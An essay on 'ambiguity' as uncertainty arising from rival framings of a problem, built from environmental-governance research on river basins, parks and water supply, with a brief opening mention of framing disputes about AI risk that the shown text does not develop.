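# Ambiguity: uncertainty that comes from rival framings of a problem, and its use for disagreements about AI risk

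## What is a frame, and which kinds of uncertainty were recognised before ambiguity?

Some researchers on environmental management use "ambiguity" to mean the uncertainty that arises when people understand one problem in different ways, each of them defensible. The idea developed in work on rivers, wetlands and irrigation, where farmers, engineers, conservationists and governments depend on one another and often cannot agree on what the problem is. *Toward a Relational Concept of Uncertainty* (2008), by Marcela Brugnach, Art Dewulf and two colleagues, describes ambiguity alongside two older kinds of uncertainty, missing knowledge and the unpredictability of the world.

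Two disputes about artificial intelligence may be examples of ambiguity, the uncertainty that comes from rival framings of a problem. One is over whether to attend first to the harm that AI systems already do or to the risk that AI leads to human extinction. The other is over whether the danger lies in what a model can do or in what people do with it. Whether these disputes count as ambiguity depends on what a frame is and on how much older terms for uncertainty could already express.

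Brugnach and colleagues explain frames with an example from Barbara Gray, a scholar of organisations and conflict. In a conflict over a nature park, the authorities saw a question of compensation payments, while the local people saw a threat to their identity. The two sides could have agreed on the park's boundaries, its rules and the number of households inside it, and still disagreed about what would count as a solution. Money addresses the problem as the authorities saw it, but people who think their way of life is at stake may take a higher offer as confirmation that the authorities have not understood them.

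A frame is a way of making sense of a situation that settles what the problem is, what belongs to it and who is concerned. Framing is the process in which people form, defend and change frames, often in dealing with one another. In the lecture slides *Uncertainty of a third kind*, Dewulf (2012) observes that a problem is a gap between a current situation and a desired one, and that somebody has to construct this gap, using interests, norms and values as well as facts. People can differ in what they include in the issue (selecting), what they put at the centre (focusing), and which element they treat as the larger whole that contains the others (embedding).

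His example is the Guadiana river. Some people there speak of insufficient supply: agriculture needs water, farmers have a right to pump it, and a transfer of water to another province makes things worse. Others speak of excessive consumption: farming disturbs a valuable wetland, European Union policies favour unsuitable crops, and farmers extract water illegally while nobody enforces the law. Only the first account includes the transfer, and only the second includes the wetland. Both include pumping, but as a right in the first and as unpunished lawbreaking in the second. The frame also limits which remedies people consider. Someone who sees a shortage will look for more water, while someone who sees overuse will think of inspectors or different crops.

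### Frames in one head and frames in conversation

Researchers have used "frame" to mean different things. Dewulf, Gray and colleagues (2009), in *Disentangling approaches to framing in conflict and negotiation research*, blamed this for much confusion in the study of conflict. They sorted the approaches by what people frame, for instance the issue itself or their own identities and relationships. They also distinguished approaches that treat a frame as a representation in somebody's mind from those that treat it as something people construct together as they interact.

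The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman exemplify the cognitive approach, which treats frames as mental representations. In their best-known experiment, from 1981, they asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read that under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the second programme. The outcomes were identical in both versions, so a person whose choice changes with the wording is inconsistent. In this kind of research,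 a frame belongs to an individual's thinking and can be a bias.

In the interactional approach, people negotiate frames with one another, mostly by talking. For his doctoral dissertation, *Issue framing in multi-actor contexts*, Dewulf (2005) studied real and simulated development projects involving natural resources in the southern Andes of Ecuador. He used discourse and conversation analysis to examine stretches of conversation between the participants. He wanted to know what happens to people's different frames once they start to work together, which would be hard to learn from a questionnaire that each participant fills in alone.

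Brugnach and Dewulf take the interactional side, and the situations they study largely explain why. In the disease experiment, Tversky and Kahneman could check by arithmetic that the two descriptions matched. Nobody can do that for the nature park, because "compensation" and "identity" bring different things into the problem rather than describing the same outcomes, and there is no neutral description that could show either side to be biased. The parties also need each other. Dewulf writes in the dissertation that people who recognise their dependence on one another come together, and then encounter their differences. Under a theory of errors in single minds, the remedy would be to correct each person separately. Such a theory is less useful for explaining how the authorities and the local people might arrive at a problem that both recognise.

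The choice rules out comparing identical outcomes, which is the simplest way to detect a bad frame. People do frame problems badly, or to their own advantage. Dewulf (2019), in *Taking meaningful decisions*, his inaugural lecture at Wageningen, accepts that competing decision-makers pick labels and symbols that highlight one side of a problem over the rest. Brugnach and Dewulf count only *valid* frames towards ambiguity, so they need some way to tell a defensible frame from a convenient one.

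### Missing knowledge and an unpredictable world

The inaugural lecture also illustrates the two older kinds of uncertainty with a story. In 2014 Dewulf and his family were camping beside the river Dee in Ballater, a small town in Scotland, when it rained nonstop for 24 hours. Long-time visitors to the site said the water sometimes reached one side of the field but the other side should be safe. Then a fire crew arrived from a rescue upstream, where they had seen the river cover large areas of land, and warned that the whole campsite could be under water in two hours. The flood reached the family's tent in twenty minutes, and it came from behind because the river had breached its banks around a bend.

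Much of what the campers faced was *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from incomplete knowledge and which research can in principle reduce. The fire crew, for example, had seen the state of the river upstream. *Ontological uncertainty* comes from the unpredictable behaviour of the system itself, and research cannot remove it. Nearly half of Ballater flooded on the last day of 2015, when the remnants of another hurricane brought heavy rain while the soil was already saturated and unusual warmth was melting the snow. Nobody could have learned that date by asking around in the summer of 2014. Dewulf's 2012 slides place epistemic uncertainty in the human state of mind, which ranges from perfect knowledge to total ignorance, and ontological uncertainty in the state of the world, which ranges from completely deterministic to completely chaotic.

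Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) give the most careful account of this older scheme in *Defining Uncertainty*. They wrote for analysts who build models to advise policymakers, and complained that people in this field used different terms for the same uncertainty and the same term for different ones. They define uncertainty as any deviation from "the unachievable ideal of completely deterministic knowledge of the ...", and describe each uncertainty along three dimensions.

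*Location* is where in the model the uncertainty arises. It can arise in the choice of the system's boundaries (called the context), in the model's structure, or in its inputs and parameters, and uncertainty from all of these accumulates in the results. *Level* is how far the analyst's knowledge falls short of determinism, the ideal of knowing everything precisely. Statistical uncertainty, such as measurement error, is closest to that ideal, and an analyst can express it in probabilities. In scenario uncertainty, the analyst can list possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. In recognised ignorance, even the mechanisms are unclear. In total ignorance, at the far end of the scale, people do not know that they do not know.

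The dimension that matters most for what follows is the *nature* of the uncertainty. Walker and colleagues distinguish two extremes, epistemic uncertainty and variability uncertainty, which other writers call "ontological". They say the sources of variability uncertainty include the randomness of natural processes, the behaviour of individuals, the dynamics of whole societies and surprises in technology. They borrow an example to show how the two kinds can mix. Somebody could record the weight of every baby born in Washington, D.C. in 2000 and so know the distribution exactly, although the weights vary. When Walker and colleagues were writing, nobody yet knew how the weights would vary in 2020. They admit that it may be hard to tell which part of an uncertainty research could reduce.

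In the nature park case, suppose that an official is sure the conflict is about compensation, and a villager is equally sure it is about the survival of a community. Each may know the park very well, so both sit close to the certain end of this scale, and combining their views does not produce uncertainty as Walker and colleagues define it. Yet a mediator who has to decide what the negotiation should be about is uncertain, and so is anyone whose plans depend on the outcome. Better data on household incomes would help the official calculate compensation, but would barely help the mediator decide. The difficulty comes from the phrase "the relevant system". We can judge how far someone is from full knowledge of a system only after somebody has said which system is relevant, and the official and the villager disagree about that.

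Walker and colleagues recognise rival framings but don't give them a separate category. They write that the parties to a policy may be unable to agree on a single definition of the problem, that people see reality differently because their views of the world differ, and that an analysis should include reasonable alternative framings. They class the difficulty as context uncertainty, which concerns where the model's boundaries lie, and include "ambiguities" in their list of what epistemic uncertainty covers. They also choose to describe uncertainty as modellers see it, and set aside the policymaker's uncertainty about how to value the results. This is reasonable for their purpose, because a modeller has to draw a boundary somewhere and can treat the rival boundary as one more thing to test. But it treats a disagreement between people as a gap in the analyst's knowledge. They illustrate context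 uncertainty with a case in which an unclear formulation of the problem leads to an answer to the wrong question, which assumes that one question was the right one.

### Other meanings of the word

"Ambiguity" already had other meanings when Brugnach and Dewulf took it up. Economists use it in a sense that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described a choice between two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the player is not told the proportions in the other. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins. Economists call the second urn ambiguous because its probabilities are unknown. Ellsberg's ambiguity is a lack of knowledge, since there is only one player, the bet is clear, and counting the balls would end the uncertainty. Walker and colleagues' scale already covered it, in the part where possible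 outcomes are listed without probabilities.

In everyday speech, an ambiguous statement is one that is vague or has a double meaning. If a government promises to reduce air pollution without saying which pollutant or by how much, people will interpret the promise differently. Specifying the pollutant and the amount would resolve this. In the inaugural lecture, Dewulf cites the political scientist Deborah Stone's point that vague goals can unite groups who would disagree over specifics. In the nature-park conflict, however, the officials and the local people would still be talking about different problems even with more precise wording.

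Brugnach and Dewulf's sense of "ambiguity" is closest to those used in the study of organisations. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) surveys that literature since 1950 and finds that scholars use the word both for a lack of clarity and for the presence of several, even conflicting, interpretations of one thing. Brugnach and Dewulf keep only the second meaning. They take the contrast with ordinary uncertainty largely from Karl Weick, an organisation theorist who studied how people work out what is going on around them. In Weick's work and that of James March, as Cappellaro and colleagues summarise it, uncertainty is a shortage of information, which people can partly overcome by collecting more facts. When meaning is unclear, or there are too many meanings, people need a way to interpret the facts, and more facts will not supply one. Weick called the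 surplus of plausible interpretations "equivocality". In a 1995 remark quoted in Dewulf's slides, he described the problem as confusion rather than ignorance: "there are too many meanings, not too few".

Weick's remark needs some adjustment to fit the nature park. He had in mind confused people, who could read their situation in several ways and are not sure even what to ask. The official and the villager, however, each have one reading and know exactly what to ask for. Dewulf, Craps and colleagues (2005), in *Integrated management of natural resources*, had already traced ambiguity to the very different ways in which the users of a shared resource frame the issues, rather than to one person's confusion. A river basin can therefore have too many meanings even if nobody who lives there feels any doubt.

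## What does it mean to say that ambiguity lies between people?

Although the official and the villager in the nature-park conflict are both sure of themselves, Dewulf, Brugnach and their co-authors say that the uncertainty belongs to the group that has to act together. This theory developed in stages between 2005 and 2018, and its central step is a new definition of uncertainty.

### A definition with room for two understandings

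Dewulf and Biesbroek (2018) recount in *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* that older classifications mentioned ambiguity without making it a separate type. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who proposed a notation for the quality of scientific numbers in 1990, allowed for ambiguity in how people interpret a number, and Walker and colleagues allowed for it in where a system's boundaries lie. In their 2005 article, Dewulf, Craps and colleagues made ambiguity a separate type alongside incomplete knowledge and unpredictability, and described it as two or more equally plausible interpretations.

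Requiring rival frames to be "equally" valid is demanding, because accounts of a river basin are seldom exactly equal and someone would have to compare them. In 2008 Brugnach and colleagues required only that the frames be valid, so one can have more evidence behind it than another.

Brugnach and colleagues also changed the general definition of uncertainty. Walker and colleagues had defined it as distance from complete, deterministic knowledge, whereas Brugnach and colleagues define it as the situation in which there is no "unique and complete understanding of the system to be managed". An understanding is incomplete if a hydrologist has no figures for how fast an aquifer refills, or if nobody could predict how much rain will fall in ten years' time from any figures. It is not unique if people also hold a second understanding of the same system. Even if researchers filled every gap in both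 understandings, the situation would still be uncertain under this definition because there would be two of them.

The new definition shares some of the difficulty with Walker and colleagues' phrase "the relevant system", because it refers to *the* system to be managed, although people with different frames may disagree about what belongs to it. The phrase works if it only identifies what people have to decide about, such as a particular river or park, without settling what that includes.

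Brugnach and colleagues call their concept relational because they understand an uncertainty as having three elements: an object of knowledge, one or more actors who have to make decisions about it, and a knowledge relationship, which is how an actor relates to that object. The object here is a mixture of natural, technical and social parts, such as a river with its dams and its farmers. Next year's rainfall, for example, is an uncertainty in this sense only when someone has to make a decision that depends on it, such as choosing a crop or setting the level of a reservoir.

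The subtitle of the 2008 paper lists the three knowledge relationships as "knowing too little, knowing too differently, and accepting not to know". Knowing too little is epistemic uncertainty, and knowing too differently is ambiguity. Accepting not to know fits ontological uncertainty. The word "accepting" matters because people can go on demanding a forecast long after they have reason to think none is possible.

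Brugnach and Ingram (2012), in *Ambiguity*, give an example of knowing too differently from the oil sands of northern Alberta. The national and provincial governments see a promising source of oil, with access to global markets and perhaps jobs for local people. Aboriginal people see the land as a source of food and spirituality, and the expansion of mining as a threat to their nutrition, economy, knowledge, culture and religion. Brugnach and Ingram argue that such a situation involves no deficit of knowledge. That is a little too strong for Alberta, where the two sides could well be ignorant of many things, including each other's reasons. But their ignorance is separate from the difference in what the land means to them.

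One person can know too little about a river or be unable to predict it, but knowing differently requires at least two ways of framing the river. Dewulf notes in his slides that frames can differ between persons, between groups, and over time, so one person who changes frames from week to week could in principle provide both. The theory mainly concerns the more common case, in which different people hold these frames and none of them can manage the river alone.

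### Minds, the world and society

The two older kinds of uncertainty belong to the state of mind and the state of the world. Dewulf and Biesbroek add a "state of society" and treat ambiguity as a characteristic of it. They argue that each kind of uncertainty concerns a different phenomenon and so needs its own scale. The scale for ambiguity runs from unanimous clarity to total confusion.

We can see what "state of society" means by asking what would make each kind of uncertainty disappear. Epistemic uncertainty disappears when somebody learns something. Ontological uncertainty disappears only if the system starts to behave differently, as a river might once engineers have dammed it. Ambiguity depends on who is present, so it can disappear when people leave. Suppose all the villagers near the nature park sold their houses and moved away. The official would have learned nothing new about the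 park, and the park would be the same, but the ambiguity between compensation and identity would be gone because the people who held one of the frames would no longer be there.

The scales also vary independently. At the Ballater campsite, everyone agreed that the problem was rising water, but hardly anyone knew how far it would rise, so epistemic uncertainty was high and ambiguity was low. The reverse may have been true in the nature park.

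The ambiguity scale is the least developed of the three. Dewulf and Biesbroek name its ends but give no unit, and it is unclear whether a group moves along it by having more frames, frames that are further apart, or frames that are more evenly spread among its members. "Confusion" is also an odd name for a conflict between two confident camps. Brugnach and Ingram's description of the confusion that several meanings create in a group helps somewhat. In this sense, a meeting can be confused because its participants cannot agree on what they are deciding, even though each of them has a clear opinion.

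Interviews from southern Ecuador suggest what a position in the middle of the scale might look like. *Frames, scales and actors* (Dewulf and Bouwen, 2008) describes a project to manage the catchment of the Tabacay, a small river near the city of Azogues. The project's interviewers asked 18 actors, including a cement plant, a sand miners' cooperative and the Ministry of Environment, about the situation in the catchment. Their answers covered ten issues. Deforestation came up most often, yet only 12 of the 18 actors mentioned it, and no actor mentioned more than six issues. These counts are a rough guide at best, because people who mention deforestation may mean different problems by it, and people with different lists may be happy to combine them.

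Sediment is a clearer example of rival frames. The Tabacay is part of the larger Paute catchment, where a hydroelectric plant then produced about 60 per cent of Ecuador's electricity. Soil washed into the river gradually fills the plant's reservoir, so for the plant's operators, managing the catchment means reducing sediment. But the sand miners on the Tabacay earn their living from that sediment.

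Dewulf and Bouwen take the interactional view of framing, which looks at what happens "between the noses" of people rather than between their ears. People frame an issue *for* somebody, in reply to what others have said or in anticipation of what they will say. The written proposals for the two Ecuadorian projects fit this view. The proposal for the whole Paute catchment, which the power plant helped draw up, describes a chain of causes leading from soil erosion to trouble at the plant. The city and its drinking-water company financed the Tabacay project, whose proposal puts drinking water first and lists many more problems. Dewulf and Bouwen do not say what caused what, since actors choose the scale of a project but the scale also determines which actors have a stake in it. The case shows that frames vary with the people involved, but not how far the conversation itself produces them.

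Ambiguity can lie between people as a relation between the frames they hold, much as a language barrier does. When two people have no language in common, each may speak fluently, and examining either one alone would reveal no problem, but there is still a barrier between them. This is a modest answer to the objection that a state of society is only several states of mind added together, because it doesn't depend on any particular view of how frames arise.

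In *A relational approach to deal with ambiguity in multi-actor governance for sustainability*, Craps and Brugnach (2015) contrast three views of ambiguity. On the positivist view, science mirrors reality as it is and other interpretations are merely subjective or backward, so ambiguity does not exist. On the cognitive view, ambiguity exists because stakeholders have different fixed frames in their minds, which an analyst can list beside the objective facts. Craps and Brugnach cite the framework of Walker and colleagues as an example of this approach. On the relational view, which they favour, people construct meaning as they deal with one another and with the world, decision-makers have no final meaning to appeal to, and the world itself is "inherently ambiguous".

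This last step is hard to combine with the three-part scheme. If the world itself is ambiguous, then ambiguity is no longer a state of society rather than of the world. The scheme also depends on there being a fact about how chaotic a river is, regardless of who is looking at it. Without such a fact, unpredictability could not be separated from the other two parts of the scheme. Craps and Brugnach still call the instruments and procedures of science indispensable. But the modest answer is enough to support the claim that ambiguity lies between people, and it lets us say that the power plant and the sand miners are dealing with the same sediment.

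### Why rival frames are not rival probabilities

On the subjective interpretation, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and two reasonable people can give the same proposition different probabilities without either making a mistake. One might suspect that ambiguity is just this familiar kind of difference.

Suppose that a hydrologist and an adviser to farmers consider the proposition that the water table under a farming district will fall by five metres within ten years. The hydrologist gives it a probability of 80 per cent and the adviser 30 per cent. Then a survey produces a result that, both agree, is ten times as likely if the water table is going to fall that far as if it is not. Bayes' rule tells each of them to multiply their odds by ten:

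- The hydrologist goes from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 40 to 1, or about 98 per cent.
- The adviser goes from odds of 3 to 7 to odds of 30 to 7, or about 81 per cent.

The gap has shrunk from 50 percentage points to about 16. A second, independent survey of the same strength would reduce it to about two. The two people started far apart, but they were answering the same question throughout and agreed on what would count as evidence.

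People with rival frames lack this common question. Let Ω be the set of ways the district's future could turn out. Two people who differ in their probabilities assign different numbers, P₁(A) and P₂(A), to the same subset A of Ω, whereas two people with different frames sort Ω into different subsets. A conservationist divides the futures by whether a wetland survives or dries up, and a farmer divides them by whether the farms stay in business or close. The two could assign the same probability to every future and still disagree about which division defines the problem, and therefore about which futures solve it. They may not even share Ω, if one has left out possibilities the other cares about.

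If an outsider put a probability on the frames themselves, such as a 60 per cent chance that the problem is really the wetland, it is hard to see what could ever show whether that figure was right. The outsider can sensibly estimate the chance that the conservationists will win, but that is a prediction about a political contest, and a farmer who fully expected to lose it need not change frames.

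Brugnach and Ingram describe a watershed where everyone agrees that flooding is a problem. Environmentalists who think nature should guide human conduct want to leave flood plains for the river. Developers who think people should manage nature want a dike, and would move a local population to build it. Others want whichever solution uses resources most efficiently. All of these people could accept the same flood forecast. Brugnach and Ingram trace their disagreement to values, but people who frame a problem differently also differ in which outcomes they consider. "Ambiguity" is therefore more than a new word for people wanting different things. A decision theorist could represent part of the disagreement by giving each party its own utilities, meaning numbers for how good each outcome would be, but somebody has to list the outcomes first.

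### The Upper Guadiana

Brugnach and colleagues apply the scheme to the Upper Guadiana basin in central Spain, where farmers irrigate with groundwater. Dewulf's slides contrast two accounts of the water problem there and treat illegal pumping as part of the excessive consumption account. The 2008 paper has three problem definitions: excessive consumption, illegal extraction and insufficient supply. Separating illegal extraction from excessive consumption makes sense, because a farmer with a permit may care little about the wetland and still resent a neighbour who pumps without one.

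If the problem is excessive consumption, the total amount of water people take is what matters, and a legal well drains the aquifer just as an illegal one does. The urgent questions are how much water the crops use, how much the wetland needs, and what farmers would plant if European Union policies stopped favouring unsuitable crops.

If the problem is illegal extraction, people need to know who is entitled to pump, how many wells have no permit, and whether the authorities would enforce the law if they had the information. A run of wet years could refill the aquifer without solving this problem, because the same wells would still lack permits. The authorities could solve it by giving everyone a permit, but that would save no water for the wetland.

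If the problem is insufficient supply, the questions are how much water the region can count on in dry years, how much it loses through the transfer to another province, and where more could come from. Someone who sees the basin this way may regard unlicensed wells as a symptom of the shortage, something farmers resort to when they have a right to water but not enough of it.

A reliable count of the unlicensed wells would therefore be useful to all three groups. For people worried about illegal extraction, it would describe nearly the whole problem. For those worried about consumption, it would cover one part of the total, and for those worried about supply, it might show how desperate the farmers have become.

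An analyst who recognises only epistemic and ontological uncertainty could set out the uncertainties in a table with two columns, one for what people do not yet know and one for what they cannot predict, and a row for each part of the system. Brugnach and colleagues add a column for multiple frames. For the Guadiana, such a table could look like this:

| Part of the system | Unpredictability | Incomplete knowledge | Multiple frames |
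|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | How much rain will fall in the next ten years? | How fast does the aquifer refill? | Is the trouble a shortage for crops or damage to a wetland? |
| Technical | What irrigation methods will engineers invent? | How much water do unmetered wells pump? | Should the region obtain more water or use less? |
| Social | How will farmers react to stricter controls? | How many wells have no permit? | Is a farmer who pumps without a permit using a right or breaking the law? |

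The questions in the last column differ in form from the others. A hydrologist could answer "How fast does the aquifer refill?" with a number and a margin of error, but not "Should the region obtain more water or use less?" Without the last column, an analyst would probably leave the second question out, or assume an answer to it when choosing which numbers to collect.

Adding the column also changes how we should read the other two, because it shows that the importance of each gap depends on how a person frames the problem. Without it, the table looks like a list of things to measure and prepare for that any competent researcher would accept. The number of wells without permits, for example, is the central unknown for some people and a detail for others. A research programme that set out to fill the largest gaps would have to choose whose frame to use when deciding which gaps are largest.

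This suggests that a column is not quite the right way to show frames. A third column presents them as another set of items like those in the other two, but frames also affect what people write in those columns and even which rows they include. Someone worried about the wetland, for instance, might leave out the transfer to another province. It might be more accurate to draw one table for each frame and compare them.

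Brugnach and colleagues offer the Guadiana as an illustration. They show that people can sort the basin's uncertainties in this way, but they don't test the scheme. Researchers would need a test that the scheme could fail. For example, they could ask several people to classify the same statements independently and see whether they agree, or check whether disputes they had classed as ambiguity behaved differently from those they had classed as gaps in knowledge.

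### Ambiguity about other people and about rules

Dewulf and Biesbroek point out that people who have to decide together are unsure about one another and about the rules, as well as about the substance of an issue. They borrow this distinction from the policy scholars Joop Koppenjan and Erik-Hans Klijn, who in 2004 separated substantive, strategic and institutional uncertainty. Substantive uncertainty is about problems, causes and solutions. The frames discussed so far have been of this kind, since they concerned what is wrong with the river and what would fix it. Strategic uncertainty is about what other actors are doing or will do, and institutional uncertainty is about which formal and informal rules apply.

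By 2010 the third kind of uncertainty had also reached the modellers. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau revised the older matrix for describing uncertainty and included ambiguity in it as a separate nature. According to Dewulf and Biesbroek, both that revision and the 2008 paper covered only substance. Their own grid crosses the three natures of uncertainty with the three objects, which gives nine types:

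| What people are uncertain about | Epistemic uncertainty | Ontological uncertainty | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Nobody has measured the pollution in a river. | Climate and river flow vary in ways no model can fully predict. | People disagree about whether a city lacks water or wastes it. |
| Other actors' strategies | One party does not know whom another has been talking to. | A partner may or may not keep to an agreement. | One side sees a move as defence, the other as provocation. |
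| Rules | A newcomer does not know which regulations apply. | A government may suddenly leave a treaty. | Officials and farmers interpret the same rule differently. |

Dewulf gives an example of ambiguity about substance in his inaugural lecture. Lima, a city of ten million people in a desert, is always at risk of running short of water. If this is a problem of supply, it makes sense to collect more water in the Andean highlands or to drill tunnels to bring it from the other side of the mountains. If it is a problem of demand, because people in a desert are watering green lawns, it makes more sense to save water. Others see a failure of urban planning that has left whole areas of the city without basic services, or an injustice in how the city distributes its water.

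Ambiguity about strategies concerns what other people are doing, rather than what they will do next. Dewulf and Biesbroek mention that the countries along the Nile are unsure of one another's intentions about major new infrastructure in the eastern part of the basin. If one of these countries begins to build a dam, its neighbours no longer need to predict whether it will build, but they may still disagree with it about whether the dam is a development project or a threat. Similarly, when a politician stops a subsidy, different observers may call the politician firm, cowardly, responsible or untrustworthy.

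Some of this may not belong under ambiguity. If minutes of a cabinet meeting showed that the builders of the dam meant to put pressure on a neighbour, the statement that they had no such intention would be false, so that part of the question is epistemic. But the neighbour might be entitled to feel threatened even by a dam planned only for electricity, and then the minutes would not resolve the disagreement. This cell of the grid therefore needs more caution than the example of the politician suggests.

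Ambiguity about rules is partly unavoidable. Legislators have to write rules in general terms so that they cover many situations, and someone then has to decide whether a rule applies to a particular case. Dewulf and Biesbroek observe that this decision can depend on what people think the issue is really about, so ambiguity about substance can lead to ambiguity about rules. In the Guadiana, people who see pumping as the exercise of a right and people who see it as theft from a wetland may well read the same water law differently. This is different from ignorance of the law, which a lawyer can quickly correct, because two lawyers who know the law thoroughly can still disagree about how it applies.

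Dewulf and Biesbroek call strategic and institutional ambiguity blind spots of earlier research. They assembled the grid from existing work on modelling, conflict, framing and game theory, and do not report a study in which people used it. They also concede that the nine types are not independent, and that it can be hard to tell which one is present. For example, scientists poorly understand how much methane from the oceans contributes to global warming. More research may resolve this, or the emissions may vary too much for any research to resolve it.

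### Changing the relationship

Brugnach and colleagues define uncertainty as a relationship between people and the thing they have to manage, such as a river. It can therefore change when either the river or the people change, and people don't always have to learn more to change it. The researchers argue that a solution need not eliminate or reduce an uncertainty, and may instead reframe the problem so that the uncertainty has a different meaning.

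A water authority might want to know how high next winter's flood will be. It treats the question as a gap in its knowledge and pays for better forecasts. After some years of disappointing results, it may accept that it cannot know, and stop paying for precision it was never going to get. The river is no more predictable than before, but the authority now asks which plans would do reasonably well over a wide range of floods, and which it could change quickly if the water rose higher than expected.

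Changing the frame can also make an uncertainty matter less. If a town relies on a dike, a few centimetres in the river's height may determine whether water comes over the top. If the town instead keeps open land where the river can spread, the exact height matters much less, but other questions become urgent, such as who owns the land and what they would accept for it. The flood is still just as uncertain, but the town depends less on predicting it and has taken on new uncertainties about people.

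Ambiguity, or knowing differently, can also turn largely into knowing too little. Suppose the parties in the Guadiana agreed that the question was how both the farms and the wetland could survive a five-year drought. They would still not know the answer, and might be far from it. But the rate at which the aquifer refills would now matter to all of them for the same reason, and a hydrologist who measured it would be helping the whole group.

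Dewulf and Biesbroek warn that people who mistake one type of uncertainty for another may try to solve the wrong problem. Sometimes the mistake is convenient, as when an agency avoids paying for research by declaring a question unanswerable, or avoids negotiating by ordering another study, as if the villagers' objections were a gap in the data. A company that has lost the argument over the facts also has an incentive to call its position a different frame. Changing the label doesn't change how the river behaves. Because the relational definition allows people to reclassify an uncertainty, they have to be able to say why the new label fits better than the old one.

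## How can a difference of framing be told from a dispute about facts, words or values?

To say whether a disagreement should be called "ambiguity", we have to know whether ambiguity is a kind of uncertainty, what makes a frame valid, and how much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things.

### Two certain people and an uncertain group

Calling the nature-park conflict uncertain seems odd, because the official and the villager are both sure of their views. The science-policy scholar Andy Stirling has written of "contradictory certainties" in such cases, but a sceptic could reply that the ordinary word for this is conflict.

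Other writers develop Brugnach and Dewulf's answer that the uncertainty belongs to the group. Boschetti (2020) notes that people assessing what they know can ask how uncertain they are and how aware they are of that uncertainty. A team that has to decide also faces the question of how context and perception affect what its members know. In *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment*, written for engineers who assess the risk of major accidents, Johansen and Rausand (2014) extend the point to a single decision-maker. They allow for ambiguity when one person interprets the same information in two ways, as well as when two people each interpret it differently. They argue that these cases are the same for someone who decides on behalf of herself and others, so a mediator in the park conflict is as unsure as if she had thought of both problems herself.

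People can frame a problem differently without any of them feeling unsure. Johansen and Rausand note that a difference in interpretation may go unnoticed until analysts have finished a risk assessment, and that some of the people concerned may then reject the analysis and oppose the decision. Suppose engineers spend a year calculating how often a planned gas terminal might explode, while the residents mainly worry that the town will lose its beach. Both groups may feel well informed and notice the difference only when the engineers present their results.

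This answer works only where people depend on one another or somebody has to decide for all of them. If the park authorities could do as they liked, they might wonder how the villagers would react, but they would have no doubt about which problem they were solving. Somebody also has to hold the rival frame, since an analyst can think of many ways to frame any problem. Johansen and Rausand count ambiguity only where several interpretations actually exist.

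### A kind of uncertainty, a source of it, or neither

Other researchers agree that rival frames matter but classify them differently. Marjolein van Asselt and Jan Rotmans, who work on models for environmental policy, treat ambiguity as a source of uncertainty. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, who in 2002 proposed a way of matching methods to types of risk, treat it as separate from uncertainty.

Rival frames cause ordinary uncertainty. A bank that lends to farmers cannot tell which water rules will apply in five years, partly because people disagree about what the rules are for. But a mediator who knew exactly how the official and the villager would react to any proposal would still have to choose what the talks should be about, so frames are not only a source of missing knowledge. In *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making*, Dewulf and Biesbroek add a practical reason for treating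 ambiguity as a separate category: each kind of uncertainty requires its own type of strategy. Research addresses missing knowledge, while ambiguity calls for methods that help people bring their frames closer and make sense of a situation together.

Klinke and Renn, as Johansen and Rausand summarise them, distinguish complex risks, which are hard but possible to assess, from uncertain risks, for which scientific knowledge is insufficient, and ambiguous risks, which nobody can assess objectively. Johansen and Rausand object that perhaps nobody can assess *any* risk objectively, because every risk analyst has to choose which consequences to count and where the system ends. On their view, ambiguity can affect even the simplest calculation, so it isn't limited to controversial risks. They seem right that every analysis involves such choices. Still, in many cases everyone concerned may make the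 same choices, and ambiguity then causes no trouble.

Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau reviewed people's reasons for changing the uncertainty framework by Walker and colleagues. In 2010 they merged several of its variants into a single framework, which made ambiguity a separate nature of uncertainty. Walker had also led the work on the original, so accepting ambiguity was a concession from the modellers.

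The new category fits awkwardly with the framework's scale of levels. *Uncertainty Terminology* (Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues, 2011), a guide for a Dutch research programme on adapting to climate change, sets out the five levels of the 2010 framework. At the level called deep uncertainty, people can list the possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood. A mediator who lists the frames "compensation" and "identity" without ranking them would seem to fit this level, but placing the mediator there would treat the frames as rival forecasts, one of which may come true. This mismatch supports Dewulf and Biesbroek's case for a separate scale.

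Political scientists have made the opposite mistake. Ambiguity is central to the Multiple Streams Framework, a widely used theory of how governments adopt new policies. Hemesath (2025) argues in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that the framework's adherents understand ambiguity too narrowly and so overlook situations with high epistemic uncertainty. A government facing an unknown virus may have plenty of ways to frame the problem but still mainly lack knowledge.

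### What makes a frame valid

A more serious worry is that calling frames valid protects false beliefs. Suppose a farmer says that pumping does not lower the water table. If a mediator records this as the farmer's frame, everyone has to respect it as a point of view, even though a few measurements could refute it. Brugnach and colleagues accept that some frames are better than others, so they need grounds for judging which are better.

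The best-known attempt to supply such grounds is *Frame Reflection* (1994), by the organisation theorist Donald Schön and the policy scholar Martin Rein. They wrote about controversies such as abortion, welfare and persistent poverty, in which facts rarely persuade anyone. They argued that participants construct the problem through frames that combine facts, values, theories and interests, so the two sides disagree even about what kind of disagreement they are having. Schön accepted that someone sufficiently attached to a frame can accommodate any evidence.

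Schön and Rein proposed a way to assess frames and did not conclude that all are equally good. People usually take their frames for granted, so they first have to make them explicit. *Building Bridges Across Frames?* (Scholten and van Nispen, 2008) summarises the next steps as asking whether the frame is consistent with itself and with new evidence, and looking at the problem from other people's point of view. In *Primary and secondary reframing* (2000), Rein later described the process as "grounded in argument, evidence, and policy debate".

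A frame can fail the two consistency checks. For example, someone who claims a right to pump as much water as their crops need, but denies that right to a neighbour with the same crops, has an inconsistent frame unless there is some further difference between them. Putting oneself in another's shoes checks the person rather than the frame. It can reveal that an opponent's frame is more sensible than it looked, but a bad frame is still bad even if a person understands it perfectly.

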